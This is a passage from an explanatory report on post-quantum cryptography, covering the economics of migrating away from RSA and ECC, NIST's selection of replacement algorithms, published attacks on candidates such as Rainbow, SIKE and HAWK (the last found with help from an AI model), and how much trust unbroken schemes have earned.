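Mosca's rule treats z as a known number, but nobody knows it. The natural fix is to estimate the probability that the machine will arrive in each year, then calculate how likely it is to arrive within x + y years.

Shaw builds such a curve from the 2025 edition of the Global Risk Institute survey, which Mosca co-writes. Its 26 experts put the chance of a code-breaking machine at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. Shaw draws one curve through the two higher figures and another through the two lower ones, using the formula F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^β), where F(t) is the chance that the machine exists by year t. The earlier curve has α = 13.18 and β = 1.433; the later one has α = 17.90 and β = 1.912. Putting in illustrative values of x and y gives:

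| Data | x | y | x + y | Chance of a machine within x + y years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical records | 20 | 5 | 25 | 85–92% |
| Bank records | 10 | 5 | 15 | 51–70% |
| Web login | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8–22% |

Only the middle row comes directly from the survey's answers. The other two follow from the shape of the curve. The survey appeared in March 2026, just before the new estimates from Google and Oratomic, but the medical figure barely depends on the choice of curve. An expert who expects the machine in 10 years can give the hospital the same advice as one who expects it in 15.

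Losing the data also requires that somebody recorded the traffic and thinks it worth decrypting, so the chance of loss is lower than these percentages, which people often mistake for it. Early machines would break keys one at a time, perhaps tens of thousands a year on Bernstein's assumptions, and modern web connections each use a fresh key. Suppose there is one chance in ten that anyone recorded the hospital's traffic, and one in ten that whoever has it uses scarce machine time to decrypt it. The 90% then becomes a 0.9% chance of losing the data. The date gets all the attention, but it may matter less than these two guesses, which no survey covers.

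### The cost of moving against the loss

The simplest economic rule is to migrate if the probability of the loss, times its size, exceeds the cost of preventing it. If the migration costs C and the loss would be L, the break-even probability is C/L. To use illustrative numbers again, a migration that costs 10 million and prevents a loss of 1 billion is worth doing if the chance of that loss is above 1%. The hospital's 0.9% is just below that threshold, and a slightly higher estimate of the chance that someone is intercepting its data would reverse the answer.

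But the rule compares migrating now with never migrating, which is rarely the choice. RSA and ECC are being phased out, so most organisations will pay for the migration eventually and can only decide when. At 5% interest, spending 10 million one year early costs half a million. That is worthwhile if migrating earlier lowers the chance of losing the billion by at least 0.05 percentage points, a twentieth of the original threshold.

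The cost of migrating could also fall as tools improve, or as old equipment wears out and is replaced by equipment with the new algorithms built in. Ur Rehman (2026), in *The Financial Impact of Delaying PQC Migration*, expects it to rise for those who start late, because they will compete for scarce specialists on a tighter schedule.

Few organisations have published a figure for C. In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving the US government's priority systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. No comparable official figure exists for the loss, so the break-even probability has to be calculated from an assumed one. It would be 10% for a loss of $71 billion and 1% for a loss of $710 billion.

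### What waiting can buy

Delaying an expensive, hard-to-reverse decision may give an organisation time to learn something useful. Economists call this benefit option value, and it can justify waiting even when the investment looks profitable today. An organisation that waits to migrate may get smaller signatures or better-tested software, or learn that one of the candidate algorithms has been broken. One that had rushed to adopt SIKE or Rainbow, two candidates that were later broken, would have had to migrate twice.

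Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, which undermines the case for waiting when data must stay secret. Waiting has value only if the data can still be protected afterwards, and recorded traffic can't be. Simon Baradziej, whose 2026 comparison of migration models Shaw summarises, observes that under interception, deferral loses the value it would normally preserve. He attributes the models' conflicting advice to how they represent the arrival of a quantum computer that can break current encryption, what discount rate they use, and whether they count interception as a harm today.

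For example, suppose waiting a year lets a company avoid a 20% risk of having to do a 10 million migration twice, which makes the wait worth 2 million. Suppose it also sends secrets worth 50 million during that year. Waiting is then a mistake if the chance that someone records those secrets and later decrypts them is above 4%. If the company sends no long-lived secrets, waiting saves it an expected 2 million.

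An organization can also start without migrating everything at once. In its December 2026 advisory, the NSA told operators to accelerate immediately, but the first of its six steps is to inventory the cryptography in use (R Street Institute, *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?*, 2026). An inventory is useful whether a quantum computer that can break current cryptography arrives in 2030 or 2050, so waiting for better algorithms is no reason to delay it.

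### The case for taking time over signatures

Thaler applied this reasoning in December 2025, recommending immediate deployment of post-quantum key exchange wherever data must stay secret for a long time. He recommended moving more slowly on signatures because they don't hide any data that an attacker could collect now and decrypt later.

Thaler also thought that haste would do harm. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while ML-DSA's take 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, roughly 40 to 70 times as many. Falcon, another lattice scheme, has signatures as small as 666 bytes but relies on delicate floating-point arithmetic. One of its designers called it the most complicated cryptographic algorithm he had ever implemented, and attackers have extracted secret keys from Falcon software by measuring physical side effects such as power use. ML-DSA, too, handles many more sensitive intermediate values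 than the elliptic-curve schemes it replaces. Thaler expected bugs and attacks of this sort to be a much bigger danger than quantum computers for years to come, and a rushed migration may take money away from preventing them. Blockchains that choose early might also lock themselves into a poor scheme.

The publisher is an investment firm that holds digital assets, and large signatures would be especially burdensome for blockchains, so its argument needs checking. Most of it holds up without trusting the firm, because the sizes are public and two leading candidates did fail. The claim about bugs is more contestable. Valsorda, who specializes in writing and testing cryptographic software, finds ML-KEM and ML-DSA much easier to implement securely than the older schemes and expects very few bugs.

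Thaler makes an exception for signatures on software updates. Laptops, routers and cars use these to check that an update comes from the manufacturer, and the key for that check may sit in the chip for the life of the device. A router that goes into service in 2026 with a fixed RSA key and runs for 15 years will still rely on that key in 2041. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NSA wants buyers to deal with such equipment first because it may be difficult or impossible to update later. Thaler adds that if a quantum computer able to break current signatures came unexpectedly soon, vendors without post-quantum signatures on their updates would have no safe way to send out fixes. He suggests using hash-based signatures for updates now, since a few extra kilobytes hardly matter there. Valsorda is pessimistic about secure hardware. He knows of no progress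 on post-quantum keys for chips that attest to their own software, and he has stopped relying on those chips.

### Why Valsorda changed his mind

For months before April 2026, Valsorda had a draft article that gave much the same advice as Thaler's and assumed that everyone had until 2035. He abandoned it after Google and Oratomic published their estimates and two Google security specialists, Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg, named 2029 as their deadline.

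Mosca's inequality shows why this changed only half of his advice. For long-lived secrets, x + y already exceeded any plausible z, so an earlier machine only made an urgent job more urgent. For signatures, x is about zero, so the test is whether y exceeds z. If changing them takes five years, a planner in April 2026 had almost four years to spare with a target of the start of 2035, but was already more than two years late with a target of the start of 2029.

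Valsorda now wants to put ML-DSA into protocols designed for small signatures, despite the awkward fit. The survey gives him some support. Suppose again that a migration takes five years and an organisation delays the start by one. On Shaw's two curves, the chance that a machine exists before the migration finishes is 12–28%. Thaler, who considers a machine within five years highly unlikely, would put the chance far lower, and on his figure waiting still adds little risk. Valsorda and Thaler agree about what signatures do but disagree about z, the time until a machine exists, and Thaler wrote before the estimates that changed Valsorda's mind.

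By December 2026 few organisations had acted on the new advice. Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95% of the certificates his firm sees among its customers still use RSA-2048 and that none are post-quantum.

### Putting a yearly price on delay

Most organisations can't fix everything at once, and a hospital with an unpatched server may reasonably ask whether protecting against quantum computers should come first. Shaw, an independent researcher, tries to answer this by estimating how much a year of delay on each problem would cost in dollars.

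The ordinary danger is simple: the chance per year that someone steals the data by conventional means, times the loss if they do. The quantum danger is r × h × I. Here r is the value of the new data that flows each year, h is the share of it that an eavesdropper could record, and I is roughly the chance that the machine arrives while the data still matters and before a conventional thief has taken it. In full,

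I = ∫₀ˣ f(t) e^(−kt) dt,

where f is the probability density of the machine's arrival and k is the yearly rate of conventional theft plus the discount rate. The exponential prevents double counting, because a secret that has already leaked can't leak again. If the key exchange is already post-quantum, the whole term is zero.

Shaw applied the method to four public software systems, with inputs assumed from their documentation. In MOSIP, a national identity platform, packets from enrolment centres must stay secret for 50 years. Each year of delay costs $10,000 from conventional theft and $800,700 from harvesting. These figures fit packets worth $1 million, all new each year, with a 1% yearly chance of theft, 90% of the traffic open to recording, and I at about 0.89. Adding the quantum term moves the packets from sixth to first on the list of repairs. In OpenMRS, a medical-record system, it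 moves off-site backups from eighth to fourth. In Apache Fineract, a banking platform whose records last 5 to 15 years, it raises some costs but doesn't change the order of any two items.

Shaw then varied the inputs 4,000 times to imitate disagreement among analysts. The quantum term reordered the list more than that disagreement did only for the identity platform. The value of the data and the share that is new each year accounted for 73–91% of the uncertainty in the quantum cost of each system's key item, while the arrival date accounted for only 3–17%. Anyone who has put off planning until physicists agree on that date would therefore learn more from a better inventory than from a better forecast. The paper also finds that working from a single list of repairs brings the loss within 5–10% of the lowest achievable, while finishing all the conventional fixes first, or all the quantum ones,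 leads to a loss 27–150% above that minimum.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the method. One analyst filled in every value with help from a language model, and correcting a tenfold overstatement in an earlier draft made the order for the identity platform depend on the discount rate. The cost model also counts all recordable data as lost if a quantum computer that can break the encryption arrives within the data's lifetime. If the first such machines can break only tens of thousands of keys a year, this assumption overstates the quantum cost, perhaps by a lot. The cost model covers only secrecy, so it can't be used to decide when to replace signatures.

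### Who has to be sure

Valsorda asks whether anyone can be completely sure that no code-breaking quantum computer will exist in 2030. He argues that even if one probably won't be built in our lifetimes, that is irrelevant, because users want much better than even odds of being safe.

This argument rightly puts the burden of proof on sceptics. It isn't enough for them to be unconvinced; they need a positive reason to put the chance of total failure very low. Cryptographers don't normally accept "probably secure". Valsorda mentions a reviewer who objected to a design, correctly in his view, because an attacker doing 2^64 work would succeed once in about 537 million tries. By that standard, a 1% chance of total failure is enormous.

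The question doesn't work as a rule for action, though. Nobody can be completely sure that ML-KEM will survive until 2030 either, so applying it consistently would rule out moving to ML-KEM. It would also justify unlimited spending against any disaster that some expert considers possible. The decision has to account for cost. A threshold of 1% suits an organisation whose possible loss is at least a hundred times the price of migrating. For a shop that would pay 1 million to prevent a loss of 20 million, the threshold is 5%, so a 2% risk doesn't justify the expense.

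Valsorda does weigh drawbacks elsewhere in the same article. He opposes making everyone switch to 256-bit AES keys because the benefit is negligible and the change would slow down the urgent work. His question works best as a reply to people who want proof that the machine is coming before they act, but it doesn't settle how much they should do.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, welcomed Google's 2029 target even though he didn't expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near that year (Schneier 2026). He thinks the ability to change algorithms is always worth having, whenever such a computer arrives. That benefit offsets part of the cost of starting early, even if the computer is never built.

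### The precautionary principle

Philosophers have tried to say when someone may act against a danger without knowing its probability. De Jong's *Better secure than sorry?* applies one such attempt, by Stephen Gardiner, to the post-quantum migration. Gardiner adapted John Rawls's maximin rule, which says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks the rule is reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain beyond the guaranteed minimum, and face some alternatives with outcomes they can't accept.

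De Jong finds the first and third conditions met. The second is harder because money spent on an unnecessary migration is also a loss. She argues that the cost of migrating would be acceptable at least if the quantum computer arrives, whereas a collapse of cybersecurity would not be acceptable in any reasonable case. She therefore concludes that a false alarm is better than false reassurance, even if nobody knows what the migration will cost.

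That last step is weak because a migration could be so expensive that an organisation would have to neglect worse dangers to fund it, and because the damage from a code-breaking machine comes in degrees, especially if the machine breaks only a few valuable keys at first. The new scheme could also turn out to be breakable by an ordinary computer, which would make the data readable sooner than if nobody had migrated. The worst case of migrating is then no better than the worst case of staying, so maximin gives no reason to migrate unless the old scheme stays in place as a second layer.

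The break-even rule handles this better when people have at least rough probabilities. It also quantifies a principle that de Jong takes from the philosopher Huw Price, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Doubling the loss, L, halves the break-even probability, C/L. Someone who distrusts every forecast can still work out the break-even probability and ask whether they would defend a lower estimate.

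De Jong's more lasting point is that the people at risk often don't make the decision. Nearly everyone who uses the internet is exposed, but a patient can't migrate a hospital's computers. A hospital that counts only its own fines and legal bills might put L at 100 million, and with a cost of 10 million it would wait until the risk reached 10%. If the harm to patients raises L to 1 billion, the hospital should act at 1%.

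## How replacements were chosen in a public competition

Organisations that decide to migrate usually use whatever algorithms their browsers, cloud providers and regulators support, and most of those follow NIST. Nobody can prove that any of the candidate algorithms is hard to break, so NIST asked cryptographers everywhere to submit schemes, published them in full and allowed years for anyone to attack them. It then chose among the schemes that had not been broken.

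### From 82 submissions to the first standards

NIST called for candidate algorithms in December 2016. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes how it narrowed the field. By the deadline in November 2017, NIST had received 82 candidates, of which 69 met its formal requirements. Researchers broke several within weeks of publication. NIST kept 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. Seven of the 15 were finalists, which it considered nearly ready, and eight were alternates. Some alternates were slow, but NIST was very confident in their security. Others ran well but needed more study, and NIST included a few partly for variety.

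The call listed three criteria: security, which NIST ranked highest, then cost and performance, and finally the characteristics of the algorithm and its implementations. A general-purpose encryption scheme had to withstand an attacker who can get the receiver to decrypt any message except the one under attack. A signature scheme had to prevent an attacker from forging a signature on a new message, even after collecting signatures on messages of their choice. NIST encouraged teams to prove that their schemes met these requirements. Such a proof assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, so it gives no protection if the problem turns out to be easy, and SIKE failed completely in 2022 despite having one.

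In July 2022 NIST selected Kyber for key exchange and three signature schemes: Dilithium as the main choice, Falcon for its small signatures, and the hash-based SPHINCS+. NIST (2024) published the first three final standards on August 13, 2024, renaming Kyber to ML-KEM, Dilithium to ML-DSA, and SPHINCS+ to SLH-DSA. It left Falcon for a separate standard, named FN-DSA.

Four other key-exchange candidates (BIKE, Classic McEliece, HQC and SIKE) went into a fourth round, from which NIST picked HQC in March 2025. NIST also opened a new call for signatures in September 2022 to reduce its dependence on structured lattices, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*. It accepted 40 candidates in 2023 and kept 14 in 2024. In May 2026, *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*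 (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) named nine for a third round. That round is expected to last about two years, according to HSToday's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms for Third Review*, so new signature standards are unlikely before the second half of 2028.

| Purpose | Scheme | Family | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key exchange | ML-KEM | structured lattices | standard since 2024 |
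| Key exchange, backup | HQC | error-correcting codes | chosen in 2025, standard unfinished |
| Signatures | ML-DSA | structured lattices | standard since 2024 |
| Signatures, backup | SLH-DSA | hash functions | standard since 2024 |
| Signatures, compact | Falcon (FN-DSA) | structured lattices | selected in 2022, separate standard |
| Further signatures | eight candidates | mostly multivariate | third round |

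### How much speed should count

Most of the serious candidates computed quickly, but they differed far more in how much data they had to send. NIST compared them partly with a benchmark that added 2,000 processor cycles for every byte transmitted. The smallest version of Kyber sends 1,568 bytes in one key exchange, which adds about 3 million cycles, while the computation itself takes roughly a hundred thousand on a desktop processor. FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, sends about 19,000 bytes, which would add nearly 39 million cycles. Classic McEliece has a public key of 261,120 bytes, which would add more than 500 million.

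NIST dropped FrodoKEM in 2022, mainly because of this gap. The agency was comfortable with the security of Classic McEliece, the most thoroughly studied candidate, but thought its keys were too large for most applications.

Critics object that this gives up safety for a reduction in data that many users wouldn't notice. A private network that sets up one connection a day can handle 19,000 bytes. It can also download a McEliece key once and reuse it, which adds almost no data per connection. Germany's federal information security agency, the BSI, was more cautious than NIST and has recommended both FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece. The attack on structured lattices that Anthropic presented in November 2026 is nowhere near practical, but it also strengthens the case for FrodoKEM, which lacks the symmetry the attack exploits.

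The argument for choosing a fast scheme is that it protects people only once they use it. In its earlier hash function competition, NIST required an excessive level of security. The winner, SHA-3, is slower than it needed to be, and complaints about its performance delayed its use. ML-KEM spread quickly because it adds little overhead to a web connection. If FrodoKEM had been the only standard, much of the traffic that now uses post-quantum encryption might still rely on X25519 alone. That is a good reason to make ML-KEM the default, but it doesn't explain why NIST couldn't also standardise a more conservative scheme for users who can accept the extra overhead.

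### Confidence in the underlying problem

Kyber and its closest rivals, NTRU and Saber, all use structured lattices and perform about equally well, so NIST could not choose between them on speed. It was confident in all three and preferred Kyber partly because it found Kyber's underlying problem, a structured form of learning with errors, marginally more convincing. NIST warned that it might still switch to NTRU if the owners of patents relevant to Kyber didn't sign licensing agreements by the end of 2022.

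Bernstein has long argued that NIST overrated Kyber's safety compared with NTRU, which dates from the 1990s. He had a stake in the outcome, having helped design SPHINCS+, which NIST chose, and NTRU Prime and Classic McEliece, which it did not. Still, his complaint points to a limit on how open the contest was. Anyone could read the submissions and publish an attack, but NIST made the final choice among candidates that nobody had broken. Alagic and colleagues say the selections resulted from both public feedback and internal analysis. In 2022 Bernstein sued NIST for records of that internal work, including its contacts with the NSA.

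A preference described as marginal is weak evidence that one problem is harder than another. The attacks are better evidence of which candidates to avoid, and three of those attacks came very late.

### Rainbow: a weekend on a laptop

Rainbow was one of the three signature finalists. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations, and a signature is a set of values that solves them for a particular message. The signer has a secret way of sorting the unknowns into two kinds, "oil" and "vinegar", so that no oil unknown multiplies another. The signer picks random values for the vinegar unknowns, which leaves linear equations in the oil unknowns that are easy to solve. An older scheme, UOV (unbalanced oil and vinegar), does this once, while Rainbow does it in two layers to make keys and signatures smaller.

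Ward Beullens showed in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022) that the extra layer exposes the secret key. The version he broke had 64 equations in 96 unknowns, each taking one of 16 values. He used randomly chosen values to derive 64 linear equations from the public quadratic ones. Because of the extra layer, there is about one chance in 16 that part of the secret key satisfies all of them. When it does, the linear equations eliminate 64 unknowns and leave a quadratic system in only 32, which a laptop can solve. Otherwise, the attacker tries again with other values. Finding the key took 53 hours on average.

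That version came from the second round, and Rainbow's designers had since enlarged it slightly. They could have enlarged it again, but Rainbow would then have lost most of its advantage over plain UOV. NIST dropped Rainbow in July 2022.

### SIKE: an hour on one core

SIKE descended from a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Each side takes a secret route from a public elliptic curve to another curve and publishes the curve it reaches. For both sides to reach the same final curve, each must also publish where its route sends certain agreed points. Cryptographers had worried about these extra points for years and had used them to attack some unusual variants, but nobody had found how to use them against SIKE itself.

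NIST promoted SIKE to the fourth round on July 5, 2022. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022). They used Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about maps that start from a pair of elliptic curves. An attacker guesses the first step of the secret route and combines the guess with the published points to build such a map. If the guess is right, the map ends at another pair of curves. Otherwise, it almost certainly ends at a different kind of object, and the attacker guesses again.

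The attacker can therefore find the route one step at a time. In the smallest version of SIKE, one side's route has 137 steps with three choices at each, or about 2^217 possible routes, but testing each step separately takes only a few hundred checks. The first program took about an hour on a single processor core, and a later version took about ten minutes. The attack also broke the largest version of SIKE in less than a day, so bigger keys did not prevent it. Eleven years after the original proposal, the designers accepted that SIKE was insecure.

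The attack doesn't break every isogeny scheme. SQIsign, a signature scheme in the current third round, doesn't publish the images of points under its secret isogeny, which the attack needs.

### HAWK: 60 hours of computer search

HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine signature candidates that NIST promoted in May 2026. It appealed because its signatures were small and fast and didn't need Falcon's delicate floating-point arithmetic. The secret key describes an ordinary square grid in about a thousand dimensions. The public key gives the lengths and angles of a skewed set of steps that generate the same grid. An attacker has to recover a set of perpendicular steps from this information.

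Two researchers at Anthropic published a shortcut for recovering HAWK's secret key in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026). Most of the shortcut came from the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK's numbers are polynomials in a symbol ζ, and replacing ζ by −ζ flips the sign of every odd power, so that 3 + 2ζ − ζ³ becomes 3 − 2ζ + ζ³. If B is the secret key and τ(B) is the same key after the flip, the attack looks for V = B⁻¹τ(B), which measures how much the flip changes the key.

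The attacker doesn't know B, but can write linear equations for V using only the public key. The solutions to these equations form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. After finding V, the attacker can derive a key that works just as well as the real one for signing.

The attack is faster because its hardest step, finding the shortest vector in a lattice, is smaller. For HAWK-512, the designers thought an attacker would have to do this in 452 dimensions, but the new attack needs only 257. By the designers' own method of estimating, this reduces one search from 2^141 elementary operations to 2^86. The attack may need about 2^22 searches, for a total of at most 2^108 operations, compared with the designers' estimate of 2^150. For HAWK-1024, the total falls from 2^288 to at most 2^182. A less rigorous estimate in the same paper is as low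 as 2^81 for HAWK-512.

Nobody has broken HAWK-512 in practice. Straznickas and Weis did not try to, but they recovered two secret keys for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, each within a few hours on a 96-core server. Still, 2^108 operations to break HAWK-512 is far below the 2^143 that NIST uses as a yardstick for its lowest security level. HAWK-1024 could still have met that level, but its signatures are 1,221 bytes, compared with 555 for HAWK-512 and 666 for Falcon at that level.

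Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattices, and mostly advised on how to organise the work. Two copies of Claude examined the central idea. One rejected it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

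HAWK's own designers did much of the groundwork. One of them, Léo Ducas, had devised the method for searching such lattices in half the dimension. Van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who is also on the HAWK team, had shown in *HAWK* (2025) that an unexpected symmetry of the key lattice would help an attacker, while stating that their work did not affect HAWK's security. They had no way to find such a symmetry from the public key, and V supplies one.

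Other researchers were also finding attacks on HAWK. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) posted a different one in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. It would need searches in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512, which is better than earlier proven methods but weaker than the attack that needs 257. In June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, had described an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially. It depends on four unproved assumptions about numbers. If those hold, larger keys would not have protected HAWK.

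Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, about 17 hours after the public post, according to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026). They had already had weeks to examine the attack, so the speed of the withdrawal is less remarkable than it sounds.

### How many submissions fell

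In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Bernstein tried to measure the risk by going back to the 69 submissions that NIST accepted in 2017. He counted a submission as broken if known attacks made its smallest version easier to break than AES-128, the minimum strength NIST had asked for. Some of the schemes he counted as broken are therefore still too hard for anyone to break in practice.

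| Group | Share broken by 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| All 69 accepted submissions | 48% |
| Those still unbroken at the end of the first round | 25% |
| Those that NIST selected for the second round | 36% |

Schemes that survived a year of public attack failed about half as often as the whole group, so that year clearly removed many bad schemes. Surprisingly, the survivors that NIST's experts selected failed more often than the survivors as a whole, as the last row shows.

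Bernstein treats this as a warning against assuming that a selection process lowers risk. One possible explanation is NIST's interest in speed, since designers often gain speed by adding structure or trimming safety margins. But cryptographers also had much more reason to attack schemes that were still in the competition, so a submission that NIST dropped in 2019 may look unbroken only because nobody tried to break it afterwards. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations. They are also minimums, as Bernstein stresses, because they exclude unpublished attacks.

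### Did the filter work?

Anthropic describes the HAWK attack as an expected result, because the contest is meant to find weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme. The record supports this, since Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK were all broken before NIST had standardised them, and the attackers published their methods for everyone to check. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they combined it with X25519, so breaking SIKE alone would not expose that traffic.

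The timing of the attacks is less reassuring, because Beullens published about five months before NIST announced its winners, and Castryck and Decru published less than four weeks after NIST had promoted SIKE. NIST ended each round according to its schedule, while new attacks were still appearing. Beullens could have had his idea in 2025 instead of 2022. Kani's theorem had been in print for 14 years when Jao and De Feo proposed their key exchange, and another 11 years passed before anyone used the theorem to attack it.

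In the May 2026 report that promoted HAWK, NIST's reviewers asked for more analysis of the exact problem that failed two months later, but they missed the attack. They also wrote that earlier attack methods "currently appear inapplicable" to the kind of numbers HAWK uses, which was true of the methods published by then.

So the competition removes weak schemes well but gives little idea of how many remain. The failures were not spread evenly, which gives some guidance about where to look. The 15 candidates in the 2020 round included seven lattice schemes, three based on codes and two built from hash functions or ciphers. Attacks had forced out none of these twelve by the end of 2022. The other three had all failed by then. They were SIKE, the only isogeny scheme, and the only two multivariate schemes, Rainbow and GeMSS, the second of which lost much of its security to an attack in 2021.

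HAWK, a lattice scheme that got through two rounds, is a partial exception. But its security depended on the difficulty of recognising a disguised square grid, a much newer basis for cryptography than learning with errors. Straznickas and Weis found that their construction does not carry over to Falcon. One can therefore tell little about a scheme's safety from the fact that it uses lattices, without also knowing which lattice problem it uses and how long people have attacked that problem.

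The HAWK attack also changes how competitions can review candidates. Until recently, the scrutiny a candidate received depended on how much spare research time a few specialists chose to give it. For $100,000, a competition could now commission a search like Anthropic's on every finalist. Such a search can miss weaknesses too, but it would be odd to promote another candidate without one.

### Choosing from different families

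NIST's other defence is to avoid depending on one kind of mathematics. It selected SPHINCS+, despite its large and slow signatures, so that signature schemes would not all rely on lattices, and it chose HQC for key exchange for the same reason.

A spare can be worth having even if it is less trustworthy than the main scheme. Suppose lattice schemes have a 5% chance of failing over some period and the spare has a 25% chance. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both happen is only 1.25%. If a single discovery could break both, the figure may be much closer to 5%, and the spare adds little. The most important quality in a spare is therefore how different it is from the main scheme.

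HQC uses a public error-correcting code instead of a lattice, but it is not completely different from ML-KEM. The sender encodes the message with the code and then adds noise. The receiver's secret removes most of the noise, and the code corrects the rest. HQC shrinks its keys with the same sort of row-shifting trick as ML-KEM, and codes and lattices are related closely enough that Barak treats them as one foundation. Classic McEliece avoids the shifting trick and has withstood attack since 1978, so it would have been a more independent backup. HQC was chosen because it is smaller, at about 7 kilobytes for a key exchange.

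NIST also preferred HQC to BIKE, which is smaller still. In both schemes the receiver occasionally fails to recover a message, and an attacker who can cause enough failures may learn the secret key. NIST considered the analysis of those failures more mature for HQC. This time it put confidence ahead of speed, though both schemes were fast enough.

Seeking variety is risky because it pushes NIST towards families that people have studied less or broken before. Of the eight signature candidates that remain, four (UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA) use the oil-and-vinegar idea behind Rainbow. They lack Rainbow's second layer, which Beullens exploited, and Beullens himself designed MAYO. Still, a new attack on plain oil and vinegar could remove half the candidates at once. Of the other four, SQIsign uses isogenies, SDitH uses codes, FAEST relies on AES, and MQOM relies on general quadratic equations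 with no hidden oil-and-vinegar structure.

In August 2026, *Full-Key Recovery and Forgery from One MQOM v2.1 Signature* (2026) presented an attack on MQOM that recovers the whole secret key from a single ordinary signature and forges a new signature that the official software accepts. The attack's estimated computation is below the benchmark for MQOM's security level. The attack uses information that the signature reveals, so a redesign might repair MQOM without replacing its underlying mathematical problem.

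In December 2026, as US agencies urged everyone to migrate faster, Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) pointed out that the standard for HQC, a backup algorithm, was still unfinished. Signatures already have a backup in SLH-DSA, which has been ready since 2024 for anyone who can accept its large signatures.

Even a finished HQC standard would protect only future messages, not traffic that an eavesdropper had already recorded under ML-KEM alone.

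## How much trust an unbroken scheme has earned

Nobody has found a practical break of ML-KEM, but the same was true of SIKE until July 2022. A scheme may be unbroken because it is secure or because the people attacking it missed something. The more likely they were to find a weakness if one existed, the more their failure should reassure users.

### What a failed search is worth

Imagine 100 new schemes, 20 of which have a feasible attack that nobody knows yet. Researchers study all of them for some years, with an 80% chance of finding each attack. On average they break 16 schemes and leave 84, of which 4 are breakable. An organisation that adopts one of the survivors therefore has about a 5% risk of choosing a breakable scheme. If the researchers had only a 40% chance of finding each attack, they would on average break 8 schemes and leave 92, of which 12 would be breakable, and the risk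 would be about 13%.

In general, let q be the probability, before anyone looks, that a feasible attack exists, and let d be the probability that the search would have found it. After the search fails, the probability that an attack exists is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

The numerator is the chance that an attack exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the chance that the search finds nothing, whether or not an attack exists.

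| | d = 0.4 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q = 0.05 | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| q = 0.2 | 13% | 5% | 1% |
| q = 0.5 | 38% | 17% | 5% |

A scheme that initially had a 50% chance of being breakable and survived an excellent search for attacks is therefore as safe as one that started at 20% and survived a good search. Nobody can measure these probabilities directly. Bernstein counted 48% of the 2017 submissions as broken by 2023, which suggests that 20% would have been too optimistic for an average new design, although some of those attacks need more computation than anyone can perform.

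### When the search was weaker than people thought

The risk can rise from 5% to 13% without any news about the scheme itself. Suppose cryptographers believe that expert review finds 80% of attacks, and then a new method quickly breaks another scheme that the experts had failed to break. The cryptographers lower their estimate of d, so every other scheme they trusted because of the same experts' review now looks riskier, including schemes that the new method does not affect.

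The attack on HAWK was an event of this kind, since an AI system needed about 60 hours to find what two rounds of review had missed. One case can't show that d was 0.4 rather than 0.8, but there is other evidence from the same summer. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents produce many candidate attacks on published designs, most of them worthless, and used exact tests to throw out the bad ones. Eight constructions failed at sizes or on claims that their designers had stated. In one lattice-based voting protocol, a voter under pressure could no longer hide how they had voted. Every failure was in what the designers had built on top of a hard problem, not in the hard problem itself. These results are a reason to lower d for reviews of new constructions. They are weaker evidence about learning with errors, which far more people have attacked.

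Classic McEliece is a more troubling case because the main reason to trust it is its age. In August 2026 Ashrujit Ghoshal, Yuval Ishai, Aayush Jain and Nuozhou Sun published a much faster way to tell a McEliece public key from random data. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) says this is not a break, because the scheme never relied on its keys looking random. But Chris Peikert, a leading lattice cryptographer, explained in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026) that the same technique extends to decrypting messages. The four researchers have evidence for some of the steps in that extension but can't yet prove them. As Peikert recalled, telling a real key from a random one would take about 2^115 operations.

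The four found the attack on McEliece unintentionally, through an obstacle they ran into while trying to build a tool for querying a database without revealing the query. Peikert thinks earlier attackers worked too narrowly. Nearly all of them treated the public code as if it were random and looked for faster ways to correct the errors in it, and few studied the structure of the key.

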